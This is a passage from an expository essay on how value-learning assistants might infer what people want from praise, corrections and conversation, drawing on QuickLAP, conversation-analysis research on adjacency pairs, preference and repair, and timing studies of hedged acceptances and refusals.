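An assistant learning values should therefore infer what a person would have to want in order to say "great" at that point, rather than add up praise as reward. This requires a speaker model, and people differ in how they use praise and punishment. In the first experiment, the feedback of 15 people was consistent with praising correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A dog that interpreted the second group's feedback by the first group's rule would learn that walking away from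 the house was right.

### Language models as interpreters

The early systems could handle only a small vocabulary. The program that learned from typed feedback looked for words from lists of colours and shapes, and FlightPref needed a model trained on its own game. Large language models can interpret almost any sentence without word lists or task-specific training, so recent systems use them for the grounding step.

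*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a system for robots and semi-autonomous cars with people who corrected a vehicle by steering and speaking at the same time. A driver might pull the wheel to one side and say "Stay away from the cones!" The movement shows how far the driver wants to go but not why, because it also takes the car out of its lane and perhaps closer to a puddle. The words make clear that the driver is moving to avoid the cones.

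A full Bayesian treatment would need a speaker model that covers every sentence a driver might say. Abi Nader and colleagues consider this infeasible for free-form speech. They use a proxy instead, which is the change in the car's reward weights that the driver meant to bring about. A language model reads the sentence along with a description of the situation, and estimates which features it concerns, how much their weights should change and how confident it is in that estimate. For each feature, the system then calculates

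new weight = old weight + [v / (kv + 1)] × correction + [1 / (kv + 1)] × shift,

where the correction is how much the steering changed that feature, and the shift is the language model's estimate. The variance v is large when the language model is unsure, and k measures how firmly the system holds on to the old weight. With k at 1 and a confident language model (v = 0.1), the correction counts for 0.09 and the shift for 0.91. If the language model is unsure (v = 9), the figures are 0.9 and 0.1.

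In simulations with a robot arm, adding language cut the error in the inferred weights from 0.102 to 0.044. The language model's estimates did just as well without the physical term in the formula (0.043), although the language model still received information about the physical correction. However, the simulated sentences were closely tied to the features the robot knew about. In a driving study with 15 non-experts, the combined method was significantly more accurate than either language or steering alone. Participants often gave instructions for the moment, such as "move to the right lane", which didn't reveal what they were trying to avoid. One said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle.

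The proxy is practical, but it still needs a speaker model. The language model relies on an assumption about what a person who says "stay away" usually wants, and that assumption is now implicit in its training, so nobody can inspect the option set behind it. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the language model's estimates are right on average and that its confidence is meaningful. If it consistently misclassified polite refusals as acceptances, the first assumption would be false, and the formula would treat a systematic error as random noise, with high confidence making the problem worse.

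Other recent systems also combine language with some other evidence of what people want:

- *Masked IRL* (2025) learns from demonstrations paired with language, and describes language by itself as "an unreliable standalone signal" because it is so ambiguous.
- *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has people compare two robot movements and lets them add a reason, such as "because it avoids collisions". A choice between two movements that differ in several ways doesn't show which difference mattered, and the reason can.
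- *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lets people name the qualities they care about in their own words and then say which of two movements is better on each. Its reward model takes the history of a movement into account, so it could in principle represent some of the rules that a simple Markov reward can't.

The last two designs resemble the closed question "Seven o'clock or nine?", but they also let the person say why. This seems a sensible way to build an assistant, but it avoids the problem of interpreting ordinary conversation, where people offer opinions nobody asked for and answer questions indirectly.

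### Nothing to be polite about

All the experiments that measured how well a listener recovered rewards used assigned preferences. Even the drivers in the QuickLAP study first watched the behaviour they were meant to teach. Expressing assigned preferences is a different task from expressing one's own. A FlightPref customer could consult the weights, whereas a real traveller may work out how much money an extra hour of sleep is worth only while talking.

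Assigned preferences can also make inference harder. Some FlightPref customers were supposed to want as many stops as possible, so the assistant couldn't rely on knowing what most people like. Lin and colleagues suggest studying real preferences next, partly because a listener could then start from sensible expectations, such as that people usually prefer cheaper flights. The accuracy figures could therefore be higher or lower than what an assistant would achieve with real customers.

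The lack of social pressure is a more one-sided problem. The players in FlightPref and the robot game were anonymous strangers who earned more when their partner did well and would probably never deal with each other again. A teacher could type "Not a good move" without worrying about the consequences. When the assistant in FlightPref guessed wrongly, the game asked the customer for another message, so customers didn't have to turn down a flight or find a tactful way to do it.

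These experiments therefore give good evidence that a listener can recover preferences from people who are trying to be understood, but almost none about people who are also trying not to offend. The truthful mushroom guides suggest that this gap matters, because they seem to have followed a norm of accuracy even though the tourists were imaginary and a small lie would have helped the tourists. People talking to a real person, with a relationship to protect, probably follow more norms.

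An experiment could test this directly by having travellers privately rate several flights before someone they know offers to book one of them. Comparing the ratings with the replies would show how often content and unwilling travellers each hedge. The Bayesian calculation for the flight exchange used invented figures for these two rates.

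## Recordings of ordinary conversation and the norms found in them

The players in those experiments had little reason to be tactful, but people in ordinary conversation may have plenty. Conversation analysts record talk that would have happened anyway, such as phone calls and family dinners. In their transcripts, a colon marks a stretched sound, a dash marks a word that the speaker broke off, and a number in brackets gives the length of a silence to a tenth of a second. The analysts then gather examples of one feature, such as how phone calls begin, and look for a description that fits all of them.

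### How a breach reveals a norm

When a phone rings, the person who picks it up speaks first. Schegloff (1968), in *Sequencing in Conversational Openings*, checked this against about 500 calls to and from the police and found one exception. A police officer phoned someone who picked up, and for a second neither spoke. The officer then said "Hello", and the other person answered "American Red Cross".

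Schegloff looked for a more general rule that would cover all 500 calls, including this one. A ringing phone is a summons, like someone calling your name, and a summons makes an answer due. No answer came from the Red Cross, so the officer said "Hello", which in effect repeated the summons, just as people repeat a friend's name when the friend doesn't respond.

To show that this is a norm and not just a habit, analysts look at how people react when someone departs from it. One of Schegloff's students had been getting obscene calls and began picking up the phone without speaking. This worked because the caller never started until she said hello. But it irritated her friends when they called, which suggests they thought she owed them a greeting.

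Conversation analysts say that people are accountable for departures from these norms, meaning that others may ask for an explanation or supply one. The idea goes back to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whom Schegloff credits with showing how much we can learn about normal scenes by disrupting them. If you ignore a friend who calls your name, you can say that you didn't hear, but you can't very well say that your silence meant nothing. Schegloff contrasts this with a wife who asks her husband what he is thinking about. He asks why she supposes he is thinking, and she points out that he is playing with his hair. He replies, "That doesn't mean anything," which he can say because no norm governs when people play with their hair.

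John Heritage, who developed Garfinkel's ideas, stressed that norms of this kind don't force people to follow them. You can ignore a greeting, but because of the norm, other people will take it as a snub.

Accountability makes people's explanations hard to use as evidence of what they want. Someone who turns down an offer owes a reason, and will tend to pick one that the other person can accept. In one recording, a speaker reminds a friend about some hiking boots "which you were gonna do this weekend". The friend starts to say they don't have time, and the first speaker replies "Ahh c'mon", evidently not taking the excuse at face value. An assistant that did might plan around a busy schedule when the friend simply didn't feel like fixing the boots.

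### Whose silence is it?

The hiking boots come from Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, who wanted to explain how people manage to talk one at a time, with hardly any gap, when nobody has fixed the order in advance. Speakers build their turns out of units, such as a word, a clause or a sentence, and listeners can usually tell when a unit is about to end. When someone asks "What's yer name again please sir", the other person starts saying "F. T. Galloway" before the question is quite over. At the end of each unit, three rules apply in order:

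1. If the speaker has selected someone to go next, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right to speak and is obliged to.
2. Otherwise, anyone else may speak, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on, and the rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

These rules determine who is responsible for a silence. The friends with the hiking boots later fall silent for 90 seconds, after one compliments the other's sweater and the other murmurs a reply. Neither is responsible for that silence, because neither was due to speak. In the Red Cross call, an answer was due, and the caller acted after one second of silence.

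Silence is hard to include as an option in a speaker model, because it only looks like a choice if the person was supposed to be speaking, and that depends on the turn before. An assistant that logged every two-second silence as the same event would mix hesitation with silences in which the person wasn't expected to speak.

The previous turn also affects which words are available. A traveller whom nobody has asked about flights can't say "it could work", because "it" would have nothing to refer to. So the modeller has to redefine the option set at every turn, rather than once for each person or task, and the other speaker determines much of what it contains.

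### Replies that are owed

Schegloff's account of the phone calls extends to many other pairs of turns. A question makes an answer due, and an offer makes an acceptance or a refusal due. A complaint calls for something like an apology or a denial, as when Ken tells Al, "yuh took my chair by the way", and Al replies, "it's my chair". These are adjacency pairs, and Schegloff calls the link between their two parts conditional relevance. Once someone has produced the first part, people expect the second and check whether the next thing that happens could be it. If it doesn't come, they notice that it is missing, whereas they don't notice the absence of things that weren't due.

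The second part need not come immediately. In a recording that Sacks and colleagues quote, Anna asks Bea, "Was last night the first time you met Missiz Kelly?" After a second, Bea asks "Met whom?", Anna repeats the name, and Bea says "Yes". The exchange about the name sits inside the other one, so Bea's "Yes" answers the question from three turns earlier. A program that paired each utterance with the one just before it would treat the "Yes" as confirming the name. If it also treated a one-second pause as reluctance, it would classify Bea as unwilling to discuss Mrs Kelly, when she seems only to have missed who Anna meant.

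Obligations of this kind can also lead people to ask for things they don't want. Suppose you phone a shop to find out whether it is open. When someone answers, you know it is and could hang up. Schegloff observed that many people ask "Are you still open?" anyway, or find a more sensible question such as "How late are you open?", even if they don't care about the answer. They made someone pick up the phone, so they owe that person some further talk.

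A listener using Jeon and colleagues' method would compare the question with its obvious alternative, hanging up. If the listener knew nothing about the obligation, it would conclude that the caller wanted to know the closing time enough to bother asking. The inferred reward would be wrong even if the option set and the grounding were both right, because the caller's reason for speaking had nothing to do with closing times.

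Schegloff had no record of what these callers wanted, and some were probably curious about the closing time. But curiosity is a poor explanation for asking "Are you still open?", since the caller has just found out the answer.

### The same words in another place

Conversation analysts would also object to a fixed grounding, because what most utterances do depends on their place in the conversation. People can use "Hello" to greet someone, answer a phone, or check that anybody is there, as in the Red Cross call. On a bad line, both people may say "Hello?" and neither can tell whether the other is answering or checking. According to Schegloff, they usually resolve this by asking a question that allows only one kind of response, such as "Can you hear me?"

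Analysts need evidence for their claims about what a speaker was doing with an utterance, and the best evidence is usually how the next speaker treated it. Sacks and colleagues describe this as a proof procedure that turn-taking provides as a by-product, because people have to show each other how they understood what was just said.

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) quote an example in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, although they use it to make a different point. After establishing that the other person was in therapy with a private doctor, one speaker asks, "Have you ever tried a clinic?" The other says "What?", hears the question again, sighs, and replies, "No, I don't want to go to a clinic." The question was literally about the past, but the reply treats it as a suggestion about what to do next. A system that interpreted "No" as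 "has never been to a clinic" would record a fact about the person's history and miss a strong preference.

The procedure shows how the second speaker understood the question, which isn't always what the first speaker meant. If the question was about the past, the first speaker could say so in the next turn. But people sometimes let a misunderstanding go, and the recording would then look the same.

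To interpret a reply, a value learner needs at least the preceding turn as input. "It could work" is an opinion about timetables when said to a colleague who wonders whether a 7 a.m. flight would get everyone to Berlin in time, but it is closer to consent when said to an assistant who has just offered to book that flight.

### Quick acceptances and careful refusals

People tend to accept and refuse offers in different ways. Anita Pomerantz found that people usually agree with an opinion promptly and plainly, but tend to hesitate before disagreeing and to soften or explain the disagreement. Judy Davidson found that people whose offer meets with silence or a lukewarm reply often revise it before anyone has refused it. Loughborough University's *Analysing talk* explains that replies other than the expected one have regular features of their own, and can be recognised by how people give them.

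Conversation analysts call replies that are given easily "preferred" and the other type "dispreferred". The friends with the hiking boots provide an example. One says, "Oh I could drive if you want me to." The other replies, "Well no I'll drive", and adds something that sounds like "I don't mind". A second later, the first explains, "I meant to offer." The refusal opens with "well" and comes with an alternative and a reason. It doesn't show whether the second speaker likes driving, since they may have wanted a rest but thought it rude to accept.

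The style of a reply is only a rough guide to its content. In another of Sacks and colleagues' recordings, Sara offers something to Ben and then to Bill. Ben accepts with "Well allright I'll have a", and Bill refuses with a bare "No". They also quote an observer's notes about a boy called Raymond, who complains at breakfast that he doesn't want his other piece of toast. His mother says, "You don't? Well, O.K., I guess you don't have to eat it." Ben and Raymond's mother both use "well" in agreeing, but Sacks and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate other things, so we can't tell from them how often people accept in this way. As for Bill, Schegloff and colleagues note that speakers may give a dispreferred reply in the form of a preferred one.

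Schegloff and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "preference" for features of turns and sequences, not for the motives of the people talking. Acceptance is the structurally preferred reply to an offer even if the person accepting hates the idea or the person offering was hoping for a refusal. The preferred reply is not always agreement. Pomerantz found that when people criticise themselves ("I'm hopeless at this"), others disagree quickly and plainly.

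Speakers know that it can be easy to agree. In one of the 1974 recordings, Roger asks Jim, "Are you just agreeing because you feel you wanna", and Al adds, "Just going along with us." Jim says no and insists that he agreed because what he had heard was true. That may well be why he agreed, but it would have been awkward to admit that he was just going along with them.

Confusing the two kinds of preference would distort what an assistant learns. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 travellers prefer to fly early and 50 prefer to fly late, but one in five will go along with whatever the assistant proposes. An assistant that asks "Shall I book the early flight?" gets a yes from the 50 who want it and from 10 of the others, and concludes that 60% of travellers prefer to fly early. If it had asked about the late flight, it would have concluded that 60% prefer to fly late. Asking more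 travellers wouldn't correct the error. An assistant that always proposes what it already believes people want would keep getting answers that seem to confirm its belief.

The distortion also affects how strong preferences seem. A traveller who says "Yes, fine" without hesitating may be nearly indifferent, while one who pauses and mumbles something about the hour may strongly object to flying before nine. If the assistant treats quick, plain answers as enthusiasm, it will overestimate how much people like what they accept and underestimate how strongly they object, and both errors favour its own suggestions.

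The word "preferred" adds to the problem because alignment researchers also use it, to mean the responses that a rater liked better. A reward model trained on conversation analysts' labels would predict which replies are easy to give.

### Letting people correct themselves

Repair, the fixing of trouble in talk, is often so quick that it is barely noticed. One speaker in the 1977 collection predicts that more people will turn up "cuz they won't feel obligated tuh sell", then corrects this to "tuh buy". An assistant that relied on the first version would have stored the opposite of what the speaker meant.

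Schegloff and colleagues found that people correct themselves far more often than others correct them. This is partly because the speaker gets the first opportunities, during the turn and just after it. Other people nearly always wait until the turn is over, and often a little longer. Even then, they mostly point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it.

In one case, three children are playing water tag, and Steven has to count to ten. He gets to six and continues "eleven eight nine ten". Susan waits until he has finished, then asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" Steven repeats the mistake. Nancy asks "Eleven?", Steven finally says "Seven", and Susan says, "That's better." Susan clearly knew the right number and could have said it at once.

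Tai speakers also show this restraint. Moerman (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, examined conversations in three Tai dialects and reported that repair was organised in the same way as in English.

The "preference for self-correction" is also structural, meaning that it describes a pattern in conversation rather than what the speakers want. Steven may have found it humiliating to be led to the right answer, and Susan may have been eager to shout it out. Because people leave room for each other to correct their own mistakes, a value learner should treat the absence of correction as only weak evidence of agreement. Suppose an assistant says, "So you like early flights", and the traveller says nothing for a moment. The traveller may agree, or may be giving the assistant time to think again.

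Repair also means that an answer can change after the speaker seems to have finished. Ken asks whether Al is here today, and Dan says, "Yeah". Two seconds later Roger asks, "He is?" and laughs, and Dan says, "Well he was." In a manuscript from the early 1970s, Sacks and Schegloff wrote, "All talk is repairable." An assistant that treats each utterance as final evidence will sometimes store something the speaker was about to take back.

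### The flight exchange, turn by turn

"Shall I book the 7 a.m. flight?" is the first part of an adjacency pair. It selects the traveller as the next speaker and calls for an acceptance or a refusal, and acceptance is the structurally preferred reply. The assistant has already shaped the answer considerably by naming a particular flight. If it had asked "What time would suit you?", the traveller could have said "About ten" without refusing anything.

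Since the traveller is due to speak, the pause is theirs, and the assistant is entitled to wonder about it. The parts of the reply can then be read in two ways:

| What happens | As a mild acceptance | As the start of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The pause | The traveller is working out when they would have to get up | The traveller is putting off a "no" |
| "Well" | They start talking before they know how to put it | They warn the assistant not to expect a plain "yes" |
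| "it's a bit early" | They mention the cost of agreeing | They give the reason they owe for refusing |
| "but it could work" | They answer the question | They soften the reason and leave room for another offer |

Both readings of "well" have some support. Sacks and colleagues point out that words such as "well", "but" and "so" let people begin a turn before they have planned the rest. They connect this with the rush to start first when nobody has been selected to speak next. That explanation is weaker here because the traveller has no rival for the turn, although someone who has kept another person waiting might still want to start speaking.

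On the words alone, a careful analyst would probably not decide whether the traveller is refusing or accepting. The pause, the "well" and the reason given before any answer strongly suggest a refusal. But people who disagree often begin with the agreeable part and put the objection after "but", as in "It could work, but it's a bit early." This traveller raises the objection first and ends on the side of accepting.

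The analyst would look at what happens next, which the assistant can influence. If the assistant says "Great, I'll book it", a traveller who was trying to refuse has to correct the assistant and take back something they seemed to accept. Some will say "Actually, wait", but others will say "OK", so "OK" is poor evidence here that they wanted the flight. If the assistant says "There's also one at half past nine", the traveller can get out of the first flight without refusing it, and "Oh, that's better" would show fairly clearly that the hedge was an objection. Even this is slightly biased, because the new offer is easy to accept. "Seven or half past nine?" would be better still, since neither answer turns the assistant down.

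The recordings give an assistant good reason to treat the hedge as an unfinished negotiation. A model that updates its beliefs only once, after the traveller's reply, would draw its conclusion when the evidence is weakest.

### Few cases and no motives

None of this shows how often willing and unwilling travellers hedge. Sacks and colleagues write that one person "overwhelmingly" talks at a time and that smooth changes of speaker are "common", but they don't count either. Schegloff argues that a rule is justified when it covers every case under one description, however many cases there are. Another of his papers, *On an Actual Virtual Servo-Mechanism for Guessing Bad News*, uses a single episode to sketch how people steer each other towards guessing bad news. One clear case can show that a practice exists, but many are needed to estimate how likely it is. Researchers have since measured the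 timing and frequency of some practices.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend. Schegloff recalls in *Opening sequencing* that the police calls came in the aftermath of a disaster. In 1968 he wrote that he could not say what domain his analysis held for, though he doubted it was limited to America. The Schegloff Media Archive has put recordings of the examples in the 1974 paper online, so readers can check some of the evidence.

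Recordings also don't show what would have happened under different conditions. A conversation analyst can't rerun the offer to drive to see what would change if a stranger were in the passenger seat or the second speaker were exhausted. Deviant cases partly make up for this, because they show what happens when something expected is missing. But no researcher chose who would pause before answering at the Red Cross, and nobody knows why that person paused.

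Conversation analysts deliberately avoid discussing motives, because a recording is better evidence of what people visibly hold each other to than of what they privately feel. A value learner, however, is trying to learn what people privately feel. The analysts also don't always keep to their own rule. Saying that someone "withholds" a correction implies that they had one ready. Schegloff and colleagues can defend this in Susan's case because of what she says afterwards, but many short gaps come with no such evidence.

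A speaker who follows a norm may also have their own purpose in doing so. Schegloff compares two ways for a mother to call her son in from play. If she shouts "Johnny, come home. It's time for dinner", he may say later that he didn't hear. If she first calls "Johnny?" and he says "Yes?", he has committed himself to hearing the rest. The mother gets what she wants by following the norm, though children who have learned how this works sometimes don't answer. People can also benefit from breaking the norm. Someone who is plainly awake and within earshot can snub a caller by not answering.

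A traveller offered a seven o'clock flight might hedge because that is the polite way to turn down an offer, or because sounding doubtful tends to produce a better one. The polite traveller wants a later flight, while the bargaining traveller may be happy to leave at seven if the price comes down. A transcript of the reply would be the same for both.

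## Timing and repair measured in natural talk

In *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, Levinson and Torreira (2015) used 38 hours of English phone calls to test Sacks and colleagues' observation that people mostly talk one at a time. Only one person was speaking for 95.3% of the time that anyone was speaking. About 30% of changes of speaker involved some overlap, but the most common overlap lasted only a tenth of a second. The figures on how people accept and refuse are the most useful for a value learner.

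### How quickly people answer

For *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers, Enfield and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of informal conversation in ten languages. Across all ten, the average answer began 208 milliseconds after the question ended, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Averages for individual languages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. Anthropologists had reported much larger cultural differences, and Stivers and colleagues suggest that people are so sensitive to tempo that a quarter of a second can feel dramatic.

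These gaps are so short that people must usually start planning an answer while the other person is still talking. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* cites evidence that speakers need at least 600 milliseconds to plan a single word.

Broadly the same things made responses faster in every language. People responded faster when they answered the question than when they didn't, and faster when they confirmed something than when they denied it, although the second difference was statistically significant in only seven of the ten languages. In one sample of 219 questions, "yes" answers came after about 75 milliseconds on average and "no" answers after about 400.

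A few very slow refusals would raise the average reply time even if most refusals came as quickly as acceptances. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, therefore looked at the whole spread of reply times.

### Accepting and refusing on the phone

Kendrick and Torreira collected 195 replies to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions from recorded phone calls. They counted a reply as an acceptance if any part of it accepted, and as a refusal otherwise, which gave them 123 acceptances and 72 refusals. They ignored pauses and words such as "well" when classifying the replies, so that they wouldn't assume what they were testing.

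Acceptances and refusals both most often began about 250 milliseconds after the other person finished speaking. Refusals outnumbered acceptances only after about 700 milliseconds, where the published percentages imply 18 refusals and 11 acceptances. A long pause therefore makes a refusal more likely, but three quarters of refusals came sooner. *Revisiting Preference Organization in Context* (2020) calls results from timing studies anomalies, given what conversation analysts thought they knew about structural preference.

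The answer also depends on what counts as the start of a reply. In one call, Rose invites Bea for coffee and Bea says, "Well that's awfully sweet of you I don't think I can make it this ...". Bea makes a sound 151 milliseconds after the invitation but doesn't say "that's" until 767 milliseconds after it. Refusals were much more likely than acceptances to begin with an audible breath or click (44.5% against 17.1%). If a program measured only the silence before the first sound, the most common refusals would appear to come slightly earlier than the most common acceptances.

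How a reply opened was a better guide to whether it was a refusal. "Well" began 29.2% of refusals and 4.9% of acceptances, and replies that opened with it were refusals 78% of the time. Replies that didn't open with "well", "um" or a breath were refusals only 21% of the time.

Kendrick and Torreira then separated what a reply does from how the speaker words it. Some people accept with a qualification ("Yes, as far as I know"), and others refuse bluntly ("Oh no"). The table shows their results, with percentages converted into numbers of replies.

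| Type of reply | Replies | Commonest delay before the first word | Replies after more than 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 87 | 275 ms | 2 |
| Qualified acceptance | 36 | 500 ms | 9 |
| Softened or indirect refusal | 54 | 325 ms | 17 |
| Flat refusal | 18 | −50 ms (overlapping the other speaker) | 1 |

Delay goes with hedging more than with refusing. People who accepted with reservations were often slow to respond, while people who refused flatly often started speaking before the other person had finished.

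These figures can replace the invented ones in the first calculation about the flight exchange. In these calls, people hedged in 29% of acceptances and 75% of refusals. If acceptance and refusal start out equally likely, a hedge therefore makes refusal 72% likely, which supports the theory that people who want to refuse will hedge. Acceptances were more common than refusals in the calls, so only 60% of hedged replies were refusals. Among hedged replies that came after more than 700 milliseconds, 65% were refusals. Once an assistant knows that a reply is hedged, the pause seems to add little information about whether it is a refusal, although 26 late hedges are too few to be sure.

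Like other recordings, the calls don't show what people wanted. Under Kendrick and Torreira's rule, the traveller's reply would probably count as a qualified acceptance, because "it could work" accepts the flight. The assistant couldn't tell from that classification whether the traveller would be happier on a later flight.

In a similar case from the calls, Margy wants help with bookkeeping, and Emma offers to come after lunch. Margy waits for a second, says "Well", pauses again and says "Okay" in a low, flat voice. This counts as an acceptance, but Emma immediately asks whether Margy needs it done now. Emma evidently heard some reluctance, which an assistant could easily miss if it had only the words "Well, okay".

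### What listeners hear in a pause

Kendrick and Torreira describe an experiment in which Felicia Roberts and colleagues played people simulated phone calls. One speaker asked, for example, "Can you give me a ride over there?" and the other said "Sure!" after 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. The longer the gap, the less willing listeners thought the second speaker was. In a later experiment, Roberts and Alexander Francis varied the gap in steps of 100 milliseconds. Ratings didn't change significantly between 200 and 700 milliseconds, but they fell between 700 and 800. In the recorded calls, refusals start to outnumber acceptances at about the same point.

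Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011), in *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence*, ran a similar experiment with speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese. Longer silences lowered the ratings in all three groups, but their averages differed, so the same score would not mean the same thing in each group. Theresa Matzinger and colleagues (2025) also compared cultures, and the University of Vienna's announcement, *New study*, reports that people evaluated pauses in similar ways.

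Listeners also consider other explanations for a pause. In *Pause Length and Differences in Cognitive State Attribution*, 100 native speakers of Polish judged other native speakers less willing to grant a request after a long pause. Pause length made no such difference to their judgements of non-native speakers, who might have needed longer to plan an answer in Polish. A Bayesian listener would do the same, since a pause is weaker evidence of reluctance when something else could easily have caused it.

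In *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015) tested whether a pause changes the answer listeners expect. They recorded the brain activity of 32 Dutch speakers who listened to 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from real phone calls. The researchers had edited the recordings so that either "ja" (yes) or "nee" (no) followed after 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. They measured the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger when the word fits its context less well.

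After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes". After the long gap, this difference disappeared but did not reverse, even though the English phone calls suggest that a refusal is the likelier reply by then. Bögels and colleagues suggest that listeners may generally expect agreement, or may have learned the link between speed and acceptance better because quick acceptances are so common. The effect of gap length was statistically significant in the time window that the researchers had chosen in advance, but not over the whole second after the word began, so the evidence is reasonable but not strong.

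A later brain response was larger for "no" than for "yes" after either gap. Bögels and colleagues think it reflects the social consequences of refusing. But "ja" was at least five times as common as "nee" in the recordings they drew on, and they can't rule out that this affected the response. A "no" with no explanation is also ruder than most real refusals.

Both kinds of experiment show that listeners treat delay as evidence of reluctance, but neither can show that this inference is correct, because the person who said "Sure!" was following a script and had no real feelings about giving a lift.

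### The cheapest way to ask again

People also have to choose their words when they haven't heard or understood something. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied how people do this in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language, from eight families. In 48.5 hours of video, they found 2,053 cases in which one person prompted another to fix a problem, about one every 1.4 minutes.

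All 12 languages had the same three main ways of asking for repair. People can signal a problem without saying what it is ("Huh?"), ask about a particular part ("Who?"), or offer a guess for the other person to confirm ("She had a boy?"). Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people choose the most specific form they can. People used the "Huh?" type an estimated 39% of the time when there was no obvious interference, 78% when there was noise, and 76% when the listener was busy with something else. If a first attempt didn't solve the problem, people tended to be more specific in the next one.

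"Huh?" takes the least work to ask, but it can create a lot of work for the other person. Suppose someone says "Sibbie's sister is coming over tomorrow" and you miss only who is coming. "Huh?" takes four characters and invites a repeat of all 39, for a total of 43. "Who's coming?" takes more work for you, at 13 characters, but the answer "Sibbie's sister" takes only 15, so the total for both of you falls to 28.

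Dingemanse and colleagues measured effort by the length of what people said. The request for clarification and the solution together were on average about as long as the turn that had caused the problem, and about 1.7 times as long as randomly chosen turns. The more specific the request, the larger the share of the work done by the person making it.

This looks very much like a speaker maximising utility, but the utility has to include the other person's effort. The basic RSA model includes only the speaker's effort, and by that measure "Huh?" is the better choice. An assistant that assumed people save only their own effort would misread a long, careful question as a sign of unusual interest in the answer.

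### Optimising or following a rule

The repair data don't prove that people are minimising effort, because someone who had simply learned to be as specific as possible would ask the same questions. It is also hard to check that people are as specific as they can be, because nobody else knows exactly how much they heard.

Effort alone is also unlikely to explain how people ask for repair. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, a study of Vietnamese, points out that ways of asking also differ in who is held responsible for the problem and in what they imply about who knows what. If you guess "Sibbie's sister?", you save the other person some work, but you also show that you know the family. People who ask for repair don't always get help, and the subtitle of *Conversational repairs on Reddit* describes such repairs as "Widely initiated but often uncompleted".

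Fast agreement and hesitant refusal look more like a norm. The recorded calls include invitations to coffee, offers of frozen fruit and arrangements for job interview practice, and people soften refusals in much the same ways throughout. But hesitating can also benefit the person who hesitates. Kendrick and Torreira, as well as Bögels and colleagues, quote an exchange in which one person asks, "D'they have a good cook there?" After 1.7 seconds of silence, the first speaker adds, "Nothing special?", and the other says "No." By waiting, the second speaker got a question that they could answer by agreeing. Someone who disliked giving bad news might well have calculated that silence was the best option.

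An experiment could help separate these explanations by varying the stakes. If people weigh the consequences of refusing, they should hesitate longer before turning down a close friend's wedding invitation than before turning down a biscuit, whereas if they follow a fixed convention, the delay should be about the same. None of the studies described here varied the stakes, so we can't infer from the regularity across everyday requests how long people would hesitate if refusing had much more serious consequences.

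The result would be useful to an assistant. If people hesitate longer when the stakes are higher, the length of a hesitation could reveal how much the traveller minds an early start or dislikes disappointing the assistant, though the assistant would still have to work out which. If hesitation is a fixed convention, the assistant can learn from it only that a hedge or a refusal is probably coming.

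### Other reasons to hesitate

A pause can also mean that the answer is hard to produce. In *Working Together*, Meyer, Alday and colleagues (2018) asked people yes-or-no questions in the laboratory, and people answered faster when the answer was easy to plan. Levinson and Torreira report that questions with words like "who" or "what" get slower answers than yes-or-no questions. According to research that Bögels and colleagues cite, people also take longer when they are less sure of a fact, and before they lie. In 2013, Toronto's mayor, Rob Ford, was silent for eight seconds before answering "Yes I have" when a city councillor asked whether he had bought illegal drugs in the past two years.

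The traveller in the flight exchange might be pausing to work out when the first train leaves for the airport. That pause would be some evidence of how difficult the decision is, but not of which option the traveller prefers.

The same delay can also mean different things from different people:

- In conversations in Garrwa, an Australian language, about half of all silences last longer than 0.9 seconds, and the average gap before an answer is 0.75 seconds (*Expanded transition spaces*). An assistant that treated 700 milliseconds as a warning sign would hear reluctance in an ordinary Garrwa answer.
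- In American phone calls, the median gap between speakers was 130 milliseconds when two men were talking and 30 when two women were, according to the blog post *Speaker-change offsets*.
- People adjust their timing to match their partner's, as Levinson and Torreira note, so a slow assistant may make a traveller slower too.
- *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* reports in its title that the relationship matters as well.

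An assistant should therefore compare a pause with how long this traveller usually takes to answer this kind of question. It would also need cues other than timing, such as gaze. Kendrick and Holler (2017) used eye-tracking glasses in *Gaze direction signals response preference in conversation* and found that people mostly look at the questioner when giving a structurally preferred reply and mostly look away when giving a dispreferred one. A written transcript usually omits gaze and the low, flat voice in which Margy said "Okay", and a tidied one may also omit the "well".

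*Dispreferred responses when texting* (2015) found that people send dispreferred replies later by text, as they do in speech. But a late text could mean that the sender was reluctant, was taking care over the wording, or had put the phone down.

Researchers will also need more data to work out what different hedges mean. Lai and Lashchev (2025), in *Dimensions of (dis)preference in designing polar answers in American English*, argue that different ways of softening an answer may serve different functions, and that the 200 or so exchanges in earlier studies are too few to separate them. Even with many more exchanges, researchers would need independent evidence of what the speakers wanted, such as whether the people who said "Well, okay" later tried to back out of what they had agreed to.

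## Field studies of people judging what others want from their talk

Recordings of ordinary talk include no independent evidence of what the speakers wanted. Researchers can get such evidence at a doctor's surgery by asking people in the waiting room what they want from the visit. Unlike the players in the booking game, these people have preferences of their own, and they may also want the doctor to think well of them.

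### What parents wanted from the doctor

Mangione-Smith and colleagues (1999), in *The relationship between perceived parental expectations and pediatrician antimicrobial prescribing behavior*, surveyed 306 parents bringing a child with a cough, congestion, a sore throat or earache to one of ten American paediatricians. The parents reported their expectations before the visit, and the doctors reported afterwards what they thought each parent had expected.

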